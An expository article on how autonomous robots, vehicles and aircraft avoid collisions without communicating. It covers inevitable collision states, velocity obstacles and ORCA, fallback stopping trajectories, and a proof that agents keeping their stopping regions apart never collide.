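# Collision avoidance without coordination: how autonomous agents stay safe by keeping their fallback trajectories apart

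## Stopping distance and collisions that can no longer be avoided

Collision avoidance in robotics and vehicle control means moving through shared space without contact. Warehouse robots, drones, ships and cars all have to do this while others are moving too. Engineers call a vehicle or robot an agent if it chooses its own motion. Many methods let agents exchange messages or put them under a central controller. A smaller family of methods uses neither. In these methods, each agent always keeps a fallback, which is a way to stop or reach another state it can hold safely, and moves only if its fallback stays clear of every other agent's fallback.

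An agent needs a fallback trajectory because a collision can become unavoidable well before contact. For example, suppose two robots are driving towards each other along a narrow warehouse aisle, each at 3 m/s, with brakes that can slow them by at most 3 m/s every second. If both start braking as hard as they can when they are 2 m apart, they still collide about 0.4 seconds later, each moving at 1.7 m/s.

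### Stopping distance

In the simplest model the state of an agent consists of its position and its velocity. The agent cannot set its velocity directly. It controls only its acceleration, up to some limit a, and the velocity follows. (Control engineers call this model a double integrator, because they have to integrate the acceleration twice to get the position.) An agent at speed v therefore needs a time v/a to come to rest. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance of

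v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 3 m/s with a braking limit of 3 m/s² needs 1.5 m to stop. Doubling its speed to 6 m/s quadruples the stopping distance to 6 m. The two robots in the aisle needed 1.5 m each, or 3 m in total, but had only 2 m between them.

That sum assumes that both robots brake. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) gives the gap needed when the other robot keeps coming at a constant speed v_b. The first robot can't just stop, because the other would run into it. It has to brake to a halt and then accelerate backwards until it retreats as fast as the other advances, which takes a gap of (v + v_b)²/(2a). For two robots at 3 m/s, that is 6 m, compared with 3 m if both brake.

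### Inevitable collision states

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) named the predicament in the aisle. An inevitable collision state is one from which every trajectory the agent could follow eventually ends in a collision with a fixed or moving obstacle.

Formally, let φ be a schedule of control inputs that starts now and never ends, and let Φ be the set of all such schedules that the agent's motors and brakes can carry out. Let φ(s, t) be the state the agent reaches at time t if it starts in state s and follows φ. Then s is an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every φ in Φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision. The obstacle and the time of collision can differ between schedules. For example, the agent may hit one obstacle after half a second if it brakes and another after ten seconds if it swerves.

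The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of constraints. An agent may satisfy a constraint now, for example by keeping a required distance, but still be bound to violate it later because of its momentum, its weak actuators, a disturbance or a change in its surroundings.

The size of the set of states from which a collision is inevitable depends heavily on speed. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of the 2006 textbook *Planning Algorithms*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. For an agent at rest, the region is no bigger than the obstacles themselves, but it grows with the square of the speed, as stopping distance does. In two dimensions its shape is harder to work out, because the agent can steer round a small obstacle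 even when it cannot stop in front of it. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If it can neither turn nor hover there, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in. A car with no reverse gear that drives into a dead-end alley is stuck, but its state is outside the region because it can stand still forever without hitting anything.

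To prove that a state is an inevitable collision state, one has to show that every possible schedule leads to a collision. An exact check seems infeasible because there are infinitely many schedules and each runs forever. LaValle knew of no practical way to do it accurately. It is far easier to show that a state is *not* an inevitable collision state, because a single schedule that never leads to a collision is enough.

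Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, built a method on this asymmetry. Their checker tries a short list of evasive manoeuvres and accepts the state if one of them stays clear of obstacles for all time. Otherwise it treats a collision as inevitable, although a manoeuvre not on the list might have avoided it. The vehicle may therefore refuse safe states, but it will not accept one in which collision is inevitable, as long as its prediction of the obstacles' motion holds. With a poor list, it rejects nearly every state.

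The single manoeuvre also has to clear all the obstacles. Suppose that swerving left avoids a pillar but hits a cart, swerving right does the reverse, and the vehicle has no third option. It will then hit one of them, even though it could have avoided either one alone.

Braking is a good fallback among fixed obstacles, because a vehicle that has stopped safely stays safe. A stopped vehicle can still be hit by a moving obstacle, so Parthasarathi and Fraichard added fallback manoeuvres that match the velocity of each moving object.

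### Fraichard's three criteria

Fraichard's 2007 paper breaks the idea into three requirements. When deciding on its next motion, an agent should consider its own dynamics, consider how the objects around it will move, and reason over an unlimited stretch of future. A robot that moves very slowly can ignore its dynamics, and one among fixed objects need only look ahead as far as its own stopping time. All three requirements apply to a fast robot among moving objects.

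These requirements sound like common sense, but Fraichard found that robots already working among the public did not meet them. Rackham, a robot tour guide in a museum in Toulouse, steered by a method that treated every moving visitor as stationary. Minerva, at the Smithsonian, did the same, although its method allowed only velocities from which it could stop before hitting something. Neither had noticeable trouble with collisions. Fraichard offered the provocative conjecture that visitors were avoiding the robots, and that the robots might well have hit someone if the visitors had been blind. He ran no experiment to test it. Still, a lack of collisions among people who step aside is weak evidence that a robot would be safe among people or machines that do not.

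The third criterion is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the two robots are in the aisle again, this time 5 m apart, and the second keeps coming at 3 m/s whatever the first does. The first needs 6 m to avoid a collision, so it can no longer avoid one. But if it brakes and reverses as hard as it can, it can delay contact for about 1.2 seconds. A planner that looks only one second ahead would therefore find a collision-free trajectory and fail to detect that a collision is unavoidable.

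In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of safety controllers for autonomous vehicles, looking much further ahead eliminated all the collisions in the later experiments, but the safety controller had to take over from the normal one far more often. No finite horizon is long enough in general, because the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. According to the abstract of *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of the inevitable collision states either are too conservative or give no proper guarantee, and permanent safety is not possible in general. The paper's algorithm does achieve permanent safety in two special cases.

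Fraichard mentions in a footnote that the planning horizon may end when the agent reaches its goal, provided that the goal is safe. A finite plan can replace an infinite one if it ends in a state that the agent can hold indefinitely without anything running into it. Whether standing still qualifies depends on the other agents. The separation rule, which requires all agents to keep their stopping manoeuvres clear of one another, is meant to ensure that it does.

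### Velocity obstacles and ORCA

The best-known methods that work without messages instead compute which velocities would lead to a collision if nobody changed course. Fiorini and Shiller (1998), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, do this geometrically. They represent A and B as discs, then shrink A to a point and enlarge B by A's radius. If a line drawn from A in the direction of its velocity relative to B meets the enlarged disc, the two will collide. The relative velocities for which this happens form a cone, and adding B's velocity to each gives the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that A must not choose. A picks a velocity outside this set that its acceleration allows it to reach over the next short interval, and repeats the computation at regular intervals in case B has changed speed or direction. With several obstacles, A has to stay outside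 all the cones.

When B is running the same program, the two agents weave from side to side all the way to the meeting point, as *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) describes. Both agents detect the coming collision and turn away. Once both have turned, each agent's old velocity, which leads straight to its goal, is free of collision again, so both turn back and the cycle repeats.

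The solution is for each agent to make half the change needed to avoid the other. A moves to the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, and B does the same. Suppose two robots of radius 0.5 m, 10 m apart, approach almost exactly head-on at 3 m/s each. Their relative velocity must change by about 0.6 m/s sideways to avoid a collision. A changes its velocity by 0.3 m/s in one direction, and B changes its velocity by 0.3 m/s in the opposite direction. Neither then has a reason to turn back, because the old velocities remain forbidden.

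The proof that this is safe requires both agents to reason in the same way and pass on the same side. Van den Berg and colleagues show that they will pass on the same side if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one. That they reason in the same way is an assumption about the other agent's program. If B is a runaway cart, A's first correction provides only half the clearance needed.

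Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, keeps the equal shares and makes the computation faster. Let u be the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents a collision within a chosen time window τ, and let n be the direction that leads out of the forbidden set at that point. A must then choose a velocity v with

(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0,

where v_A is its current velocity. In the space of velocities this is everything on one side of a straight line. Each neighbour contributes one such line, and A takes the permitted velocity nearest to the one it would like. That is a linear program in two dimensions, which a computer solves so quickly that *Geometric methods for multi-agent collision avoidance*, by the developers of ORCA, could demonstrate it on thousands of simulated agents. The guarantee in its abstract is that all agents will be free of collisions "for at least a fixed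 amount of time".

ORCA excludes only collisions that would happen within a fixed time window τ, so a velocity chosen now ensures safety only for that long. The agent has to find another before the time runs out, and there may be none. Arul and Manocha (2021) point out in *V-RVO* that in dense crowds ORCA's constraints can rule out every velocity. Their method found paths in many test scenes with 25 to 70 agents where ORCA tends to fail. ORCA lacks recursive feasibility, the property that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

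Basic ORCA also assumes that an agent can change its velocity instantly. In the aisle, with a window of 0.4 seconds and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the method does not restrict the two robots until they are 2.4 m apart, but they need 3 m to stop. A window of half a second would have been long enough here, but the warning distance grows in proportion to speed and the stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so any fixed window is too short above some speed. Later variants include limits on acceleration. Schildbach (2025) notes in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* that the guarantee still covers only a finite time.

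### What "coordination-free" means

ORCA agents cooperate without sending messages because their programmers gave them all the same rule, that each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. This is coordination-free in the sense relevant to fallback trajectories, which excludes messages, shared intentions and a central controller during operation but allows rules agreed beforehand. Schildbach calls such rules consensual and compares them to traffic rules, which all the agents adopt before they start moving.

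The agents then have what *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) calls state-only information. Each agent can measure the current states, such as position and velocity, of the others within its sensor range, but it does not know their destinations, next control inputs or planned trajectories. The paper also assumes that every agent knows the rule by which every other agent derives, from its current state, the region it may need for its fallback, so each agent knows a good deal about what the others can do. Schildbach's earlier method further assumes that all agents have identical size and dynamics, share a common clock and measure without noise.

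*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) had already shown what rules alone can achieve. In its simplest example, robots on a grid cannot sense each other, and the law makes them all keep moving along one fixed, snaking loop through every square. No two robots collide and each one reaches its goal, but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid to reach an adjacent square. A second law, for robots that can see the neighbouring squares, gives them much more freedom and gets them to their goals far sooner. Both laws prevent collisions only if every programmer obeys them.

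If robots can exchange messages during operation, two on a collision course can negotiate or ask a controller which should go first. They can also learn each other's plans instead of preparing for everything the other might do. But their safety may then depend on a radio link, and Schildbach notes that such a link can fail through delays, lost packets, faulty data, jamming or spoofing.

Without any agreement, an agent can assume nothing about the others except their physical limits. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* gives the example of a vehicle that swerves without warning into another's path and leaves it no way to escape. No rule that the second vehicle follows alone can prevent every such collision. The vehicle can only guarantee something weaker, such as passive safety, which means that it will be at rest if it is involved in a collision.

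Road traffic is an everyday example of avoiding collisions through shared rules, without messages. Drivers do not know where the others are going, but they can pass within a metre or two of each other at speed because nearly all of them follow the same code. Rule 126 in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, tells drivers to travel at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, and never to get closer to the vehicle in front than their overall stopping distance. It also asks for a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 m in two seconds, but it needs 70 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The two-second gap is enough only because the vehicle in front normally needs room to stop as well.

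Drivers can signal with indicators and headlights, but under the Highway Code a signal gives no priority, and drivers should never take flashing headlights as an invitation to proceed. The rules do not give anyone the right of way either. A driver should give way even to someone breaking them if that can help to avoid an incident.

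## What counts as a fallback trajectory

A driver who keeps a full stopping distance behind the car in front can always brake to a halt in lane. To give an autonomous agent the same option, a fallback trajectory has to meet four requirements:

- The agent can physically carry it out from its present state, with its current speed and its actual brakes and steering.
- It ends in a safe end state, which the agent can hold indefinitely.
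- The agent has it ready at every moment, even if its planner has just failed to find anything else.
- Where agents send no messages, the others can reconstruct it, or work out a region that contains it, from what they observe.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, require a fallback to keep the vehicle out of danger until some finite time K and within a set of safe end states from K onwards. For a car, these are normally states in which it is stationary. Studt and Schildbach require the fallback to end in a single state that the agent can hold with a constant control input. Their simulated vehicles drive at up to 3 m/s, brake at 2 m/s² and choose a new input every 0.2 seconds, so stopping from top speed takes 1.5 seconds, or eight steps after rounding up. The fallback is nine steps long because the vehicle takes one more ordinary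 step before it starts to brake. A fixed-wing aircraft has no single state of this kind, but it can stay within a set of states by circling inside a fixed disc.

An agent can keep a fallback ready by storing the old one until it has a new one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, a 2026 paper on cars with a blocked view of the road, uses this method. At each step, the car looks for a hopeful plan that would still leave it with a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If it finds one, it follows it. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback it stored a step earlier.

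*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a way to stop a car that loses all its electrics at once, for example in a lightning strike. Several times a second, a computer calculates how hard the car should brake if the electrics failed at that moment, and sets a hydraulic valve to match. If a watchdog signal stops, stored pressure flows through the valve to the brakes and stops the car without any further computation.

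Other robots must be able to reconstruct a robot's fallback, which rules out some escape routes that would otherwise work. For example, a robot might always be able to avoid a collision by swerving into a gap between two shelves, but the others cannot keep that gap clear if they cannot tell which one it would use. Braking to a stop is a better fallback because the others can calculate the robot's stopping distance if they know its speed and braking limit.

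### Plans, predictions and emergency braking

An agent follows its intended plan to reach its goal and carries out its fallback only when it has no acceptable alternative. Studt and Schildbach's planner computes both at every step and makes them begin with the same control input. The vehicle applies only that input before the next step, so it can drive all the way to its goal while still being able to stop at each step.

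A fallback is also different from a prediction, which describes what another agent will probably do. A car might predict from a neighbour's speed and position that the neighbour will drive straight on. The neighbour's stopping region is the space it would need if it had to brake, even if it probably won't. The car can work out this region without guessing what the neighbour will do.

Emergency braking is a fallback only if someone has checked beforehand that it ends safely. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) arranges a self-driving car's options in layers. If the preferred manoeuvre fails its safety check, the car can switch to another one, continue its last plan, or carry out a fail-safe trajectory, which the system checks against all the space that other vehicles could occupy in the worst case. The last layer is an unchecked emergency stop, for situations in which the assumptions behind the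 fail-safe trajectory no longer hold. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when no trajectory passes its check, so its braking lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory. Braking may be the best option left in these situations, but the car may already be in an inevitable collision state, where no braking can prevent a crash.

### Braking in a straight line and along a lane

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. The stopping distance, v²/(2a), depends only on the speed v and the braking limit a. In *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, Bekris recommends braking because it quickly confines the robot to a small area.

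A car in the middle of a turn, however, cannot straighten out instantly. The design by Beyerer and colleagues assumes that the steering wheel stays at its current angle after a failure, so the car stops along a circular arc. To measure how accurately they could predict a car's path, they made 36 test stops from speeds of up to 80 km/h with the wheel held straight. After 90 m, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was just under 1 m. A German motorway lane is typically 3.5 m wide, so a 90 m stopping region needs a margin at the sides.

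On a bend, a straight stop would take the car off the road, and driving systems brake along the lane instead. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, measure a car's position along the lane and across it, so that stopping distances on a curved road become distances along a single axis. But the tyres now have to steer as well as brake. If v_crit is the highest speed at which the car can take the bend, their formula gives a braking limit at speed v of

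a·√(1 − (v/v_crit)⁴),

where a is the limit on a straight road. At three quarters of the critical speed, the car has only 83% of its normal braking. A planner that ignored this would make the stopping region too short. Other agents can reconstruct a stop along the lane only if they know where the lane runs and can rely on the car to keep to it.

### Circling: the generalized roundabout policy

An aircraft that cannot stop can still fly in circles. Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues, in *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, built a complete set of traffic rules on this, which they call the generalized roundabout policy. Their aircraft all fly in a plane at the same constant speed and have the same minimum turning radius. With units chosen so that the speed and the radius both equal 1, an aircraft at position (x, y) with heading θ moves according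 to

ẋ = cos θ, ẏ = sin θ, θ̇ = ω,

where the dot stands for the rate of change. The aircraft controls only its turn rate ω, which ranges from −1 (as hard as possible to the right) to +1 (as hard as possible to the left).

An aircraft that turns right as hard as it can flies in a circle whose centre is one unit to its right, at (x + sin θ, y − cos θ). The policy reserves a disc around that centre for the aircraft. Two aircraft must stay at least a distance d apart, so each needs a margin of d/2, and the disc has radius 1 + d/2. The aircraft stays inside the disc as long as it keeps circling to the right.

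When the aircraft does something else, the disc moves. Differentiating the position of the centre gives its velocity:

((1 + ω) cos θ, (1 + ω) sin θ).

The disc therefore moves in the direction of the aircraft's heading at speed 1 + ω. Its speed is 1 in straight flight, 2 in the hardest left turn, and 0 in the hardest right turn. The aircraft cannot stop, but its disc can stop at once. The disc can also set off in any direction, because the aircraft can keep circling until it faces the right way and then fly straight.

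The policy has four modes:

- **Hold:** the aircraft turns right as hard as it can, and its disc stands still.
- **Straight:** the aircraft flies straight and carries its disc towards the destination.
- **Roll:** if another disc is in the way, the aircraft turns gently left, so that its own disc rolls anticlockwise round the edge of the other.
- **Roll2:** if the other disc moves off while the aircraft is rolling round it, the aircraft turns left as hard as it can to regain contact, for at most one full turn.

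An aircraft alone in the sky circles until it faces its destination, flies straight, and circles again until it has the heading it wants. When two discs touch, neither may move towards the other. A disc can touch at most six others of the same size, so an aircraft has at most six of these constraints, however many others are flying. It needs to observe only the aircraft within a distance of 4 + d, because the centres of touching discs are 2 + d apart and each aircraft is one unit from the centre of its own disc. It can work out the other aircraft's discs from their positions and headings, without knowing where they are going.

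Pallottino and colleagues prove that, for any number of aircraft, if no two discs overlap at the start, no two aircraft ever come closer than d. Discs move continuously, so two must touch before they can overlap. When they touch, each aircraft can switch to hold, which stops its disc immediately. Each aircraft stays inside its disc at a distance of d/2 from the edge, so two aircraft whose discs don't overlap are at least d apart.

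Loos, Renshaw and Platzer call this proof informal in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (2013), and give computer-checked proofs for two similar policies. These again cover any number of aircraft, including ones that arrive while others are already circling. In one policy, the disc is centred on the aircraft and its radius is twice the minimum turning radius, so the aircraft can circle either way. In the other, the disc lies to one side and only has to contain the circle. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and can turn by half a radian per second has a minimum turning radius of 40 m, so the large disc has a radius of 80 m and the small one 40 m, before any extra separation.

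Avoiding collisions does not guarantee that aircraft reach their destinations. Pallottino and colleagues prove that two aircraft both arrive if the discs they will occupy at their destinations have centres more than 4 + 2d apart. For larger groups, they prove that if the destinations are too close together, aircraft starting from some positions can block each other forever. They conjecture, but have not proved in general, that all the aircraft arrive if the destinations are far enough apart. They ran 27,000 random simulations with ten aircraft each, and all ten arrived within the time limit every time. For the conditions they simulated, this supports a success rate of at least 99%, with 99% confidence.

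### How much space to reserve

The most exact description of a stopping region gives the space the agent would occupy at each instant. Two agents then conflict only if they would be in the same place at the same time. Suppose robot A's fallback takes it across a warehouse crossing to stop on the far side, and robot B's fallback ends on the crossing a second later. The two paths overlap, but the robots do not collide, although they might if A is a second late.

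The swept path is the area that an agent passes through before it stops, without the times at which it does so. If A and B reserve their swept paths, the reservations conflict because both include the crossing, but neither agent needs the other's arrival time. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, describes a car's emergency trajectory as a path with a maximum speed at each point. The car may go more slowly and still be on the path, although it would no longer match a timetable. Bekris suggests comparing the swept paths first, and looking at arrival times only if the paths cross.

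An observer who sees only a vehicle's position and speed does not know which way it will steer, and so cannot work out either description. A disc around the vehicle solves this problem. Studt and Schildbach give it the radius

R = r + (v + v⁺)T/2 + (v⁺)²/(2a).

Here r is the vehicle's radius, v its current speed, T the length of one control step, a the braking limit, and v⁺ the highest speed the vehicle can reach by the end of the step. The second term is the distance it covers during the step if it accelerates as hard as it can, and the third is its stopping distance afterwards. The formula includes the second term because the other agents have no information about what the vehicle will do next.

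In their simulation r is 0.4 m, T is 0.2 s and a is 2 m/s². A vehicle at its top speed of 3 m/s cannot go any faster, so v⁺ is also 3 m/s, and

R = 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.25 = 3.25 m.

A stationary vehicle that can accelerate at 1 m/s² reaches 0.2 m/s within the step, which gives a radius of 0.43 m.

The formula does not include the steering angle because, however much the vehicle weaves, it cannot end up farther from its starting point than the length of the path it has driven. The disc therefore contains every possible stop, but also a lot of space the vehicle will never use. At 3 m/s it covers 33 m², compared with 2.8 m² for the swept path of a straight stop. Half of the disc lies behind the vehicle, which cannot turn round in the distance it needs to stop. Two vehicles driving side by side would have to stay 6.5 m apart to keep their discs from overlapping, although their bodies need only 0.8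 m. Studt and Schildbach's planner therefore trims the discs when they overlap.

The aircraft discs of Loos and colleagues involve a similar trade-off. The large disc is the same whichever way the aircraft is heading. The small disc has a quarter of the area, but other aircraft have to know the aircraft's heading and the direction in which it will circle.

### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

Braking is only useful as a fallback if the vehicle is safe once it has stopped. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) treats a stop inside the permitted driving area as generally safe. Pek and Althoff call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. This definition refers to itself, so it needs a starting point, and they choose a car standing still behind another stopped vehicle. The safety of every other state depends on this choice, which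 they base on traffic rules. A driver who breaks those rules could still hit the stopped self-driving car, although the self-driving car would not be accountable.

The car industry uses a more cautious term, "minimal risk condition", which the standards body SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Ackermann stresses that such a condition is not inherently safe and reports three requirements proposed by Reschka and Maurer. The car should stop outside fast-moving traffic. It must not block other road users, especially emergency vehicles, and it must be visible to others from far enough away.

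A motorway lane can fail on all of these. At 70 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 101 m to stop. If a car has stopped just over the crest of a hill and becomes visible only at 80 m, a driver with no room to swerve will hit it at nearly 40 mph. The stopped car is safe only if every driver behind it follows the Highway Code's rule about stopping within the distance seen to be clear, and so slows down before the crest. In a legal study of automated cars on German motorways, the Institut für Qualitäts- und Zuverlässigkeitsmanagement treated stopping in a lane and stopping on the emergency lane as separate cases.

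Stopping on a railway crossing is unsafe even if other drivers behave well, because a train usually cannot stop in time. Suppose a car 4.5 m long approaches a crossing at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs at least 10 m to stop. The tracks and their safety margin form a zone 5 m wide. If the front of the car is 9 m from this zone, full braking would leave it 1 m inside. The car now has to stop on the other side, where it needs enough free road. To get there, it must travel at least 18.5 m and brake at no more than 2.7 m/s². Braking any harder would leave part of the car inside the zone.

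Beyerer and colleagues' planner can treat a railway crossing as a bad place to stop even when it detects no train. But as their valve moved between settings, it passed through all the settings in between, and an electrical failure at that moment could have stopped the car on the tracks. They added a second valve that applies a fixed braking force, such as full braking, while the first one moves.

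Stopping can also cause a collision. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and both can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the front car brakes fully and the driver behind takes one second to react, the rear car hits it with a speed difference of 8 m/s. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the rear car can stop in time, but the front car needs 50 m of clear road instead of 25 m. Zheng and colleagues warn that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision if the other vehicles do not behave as the planner assumes.

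Once the first car has stopped, it can do little about a car that approaches too fast from behind, unless it has room to drive away. It is passively safe because it is at rest when the collision happens, but its occupants may still get hurt. The car behind could have prevented the collision by staying more than 20 m back, which would have let it stop in time even if the first car braked as hard as it could.

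## The rule that stopping regions must not meet, and its proof

A driver who leaves enough room to stop behind a braking car applies the separation rule to one neighbour. With N agents, the rule applies to every pair.

Let O_i(τ) be the space that the body of agent i would occupy τ seconds from now if the agent started its fallback trajectory immediately. The rule rests on the condition

O_i(τ) ∩ O_j(τ) = ∅ for all τ ≥ 0 and all i ≠ j,

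which means that no two of these spaces overlap at any time. If all the agents started their fallbacks at this moment, none of them would touch another. The separation rule tells each agent to act only in ways that keep the condition true, and to carry out its fallback if it finds no other such action.

Although τ runs to infinity, the check is finite because nothing changes once every agent has stopped. Fifty vehicles form 1,225 pairs, but each vehicle has to check only the 49 that include it.

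### Three strengths of the rule

The condition above compares fallbacks at matching times. Schildbach uses it for robots that share a clock, and compares their positions at steps 0.2 s apart. Two robots that pass in opposite directions, each at 3 m/s, change their relative position by 1.2 m in one step. If their centres are 2 m apart at two successive steps, they are 1.91 m apart halfway between. Robots of radius 1 m would overlap at that moment, so the check needs a margin of about 9 cm.

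A stricter version ignores timing and requires W_i ∩ W_j = ∅ for every pair of agents, where W_i is the region agent i sweeps through, including the place where it stops. *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles*, by Bekris, Grady and colleagues, requires a check of this kind for robots whose clocks do not agree. A robot that cannot tell when its neighbour will reach each point has to compare every position on its own trajectory with every position on the neighbour's. If each trajectory is stored as 24 positions, that takes 576 comparisons instead of 24.

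The worst-case version requires one agent's fallback to avoid everywhere the other agent could be at the same moment. If R_j(τ) is all the space that agent j could occupy τ seconds from now, agent i needs O_i(τ) ∩ R_j(τ) = ∅ for all τ ≥ 0. Agent j does not need a fallback. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, based their guarantee for an automated car on a condition of this type and tested it in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The condition is useful only if there is some limit on what agent j could do. A robot that is free to go anywhere can eventually reach the spot where agent i has stopped, so no fallback that ends at rest would satisfy the condition. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* sets the limit at behaviour that complies with the traffic rules, and calls the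 resulting guarantee legal safety.

Two robots at a crossing show how the versions differ. Both have a radius of 1 m, drive at 3 m/s and brake at 3 m/s², so each needs 1.5 m to stop. They collide if their centres come within 2 m of each other. Robot A is heading east and robot B north. B's centre is 3.2 m before the point where the paths cross, so if it braked now it would stop 1.7 m before that point. In the worst-case test, B may speed up or brake at up to 3 m/s² but must stay in its lane.

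| Position of A's centre | Fallbacks at matching times | Swept regions | A's fallback and everything B could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m before the crossing | clear | clear | conflict |
| 1 m before the crossing | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| at the crossing | clear | conflict | conflict |
| 1 m past the crossing | clear | conflict | clear |

When A is 3.2 m before the crossing, both robots can stop short of it, 2.4 m apart. But if B drove on instead, it would pass only 1.7 m from A.

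When A is at the crossing, its stopping point is 1.5 m beyond the crossing and 2.3 m from B's stopping point. The robots' swept regions still overlap, because A's current position is 1.7 m from B's stopping point.

When A is 1 m past the crossing, it clears B's lane in about 0.4 seconds and stops outside it. Nothing B does within the lane can cause a collision, but the swept regions still overlap by about 3 cm.

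A pair that passes either stricter test also passes the test at matching times, because B's fallback is one of the things B could do. Neither stricter test implies the other.

### Two robots that move at the same time

When two agents move at once, checking each agent's next stopping region against the others' current regions is not enough to apply the rule.

Suppose two robots of radius 1 m approach each other head-on at 3 m/s, with their centres 5.8 m apart, and each can brake at 3 m/s². If both braked now, they would need 5 m between their centres, because each takes 1.5 m to stop and their bodies take up 2 m. Each robot could instead cruise for another 0.2 seconds before braking, which would take it 0.6 m further. If only one does this, they need 5.6 m and stop in time, but if both do, they need 6.2 m and collide.

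Each robot compares its own plan with the other's current stopping region, finds 0.2 m to spare, and drives on. Even if both then brake as hard as they can, they collide, each moving at 1.1 m/s. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) illustrates the same failure with regions that are apart before a step and overlap after it, although each agent's plan was acceptable on its own.

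One solution is to split the slack. If both robots braked now, their centres would come to rest 2.8 m apart. Their bodies take up 2 m of that, which leaves 0.8 m of slack. Schildbach gives each robot half the distance between the two fallback positions, minus its radius, which is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 m. Cruising would use up 0.6 m, so neither robot may cruise, but neither has to brake fully yet. If each slows to about 2.8 m/s during the step and brakes fully afterwards, it uses exactly 0.4 m. That leaves no slack, so both have to brake at 3 m/s² from the next step on.

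The robots need no messages for this because both can calculate the 2.8 m from what they observe. But neither may cruise, even though one could safely do so if the other braked. Letting one go first would take a message or an agreed order.

The shares need not be equal. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) limits how two robots may accelerate towards each other and divides this limit in proportion to their maximum accelerations, so the more agile robot gets the larger share. If the two robots in the example split their 0.8 m of slack three to one, the first would get 0.6 m, just enough to cruise, and the second 0.2 m. Any division works as long as both robots apply the same one and the shares add up to no more than the slack.

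### The proof by induction

The proof that agents who follow the rule never collide has five premises:

- Safe start: at step 0, no two stopping regions overlap.
- Exact execution: each agent moves exactly as it calculated.
- Mutual observation: any two agents close enough to affect each other can both measure the other's state, and both know how to work out a stopping region from it.
- Valid remainder: after an agent has carried out the first step of its fallback, the rest is still a valid fallback, and its new stopping region lies inside the old one.
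- Compliance: every agent obeys the rule, and carries out its fallback when nothing else is acceptable.

In the version with swept regions, suppose that no two stopping regions overlap at step k. The safe start makes this true at step 0.

Any two agents that could affect each other observe each other's states, work out both stopping regions, and draw the same dividing line through the gap between the regions. A straight line always fits if the regions are convex, meaning they have no dents. Discs are convex, and so is the area a round robot sweeps when it stops in a straight line. A compliant agent considers only actions that keep it on its own side of every line, both during the step and in the fallback it would have afterwards.

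The first step of the agent's fallback is always one such action. The agent's current stopping region lies on its own side of every line, and because the remainder of the fallback is valid, taking that first step keeps the agent inside this region. Whichever such action the agent chooses, it executes it exactly and ends up where it expected to be. At step k + 1, any two stopping regions therefore lie on opposite sides of their dividing line and cannot overlap.

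The same reasoning applies to step k + 2 and to every later step. Each agent's body is always inside its own stopping region, so no two agents ever touch. Every agent also has an acceptable action at every step, a property called recursive feasibility.

Schildbach's proof for matching times has the same structure but uses a separate dividing plane for each future instant. To show that a robot still has an acceptable plan at the next step, he takes its previous fallback and removes the first step. Bekris and colleagues also use induction, for robots that exchange plans by radio and wait for acknowledgements. Each robot accepts a plan only if the plan and the fallback after it stay clear of every neighbour's plan and fallback.

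### What happens when a premise fails

The rule guarantees safety only if the stopping regions don't overlap at the start. If the two robots in the example begin 4.9 m apart on a narrow track, they will collide whatever they do. This condition also applies to any agent that arrives later. In Studt and Schildbach's scheme, a newcomer whose region would overlap another agent's has to wait.

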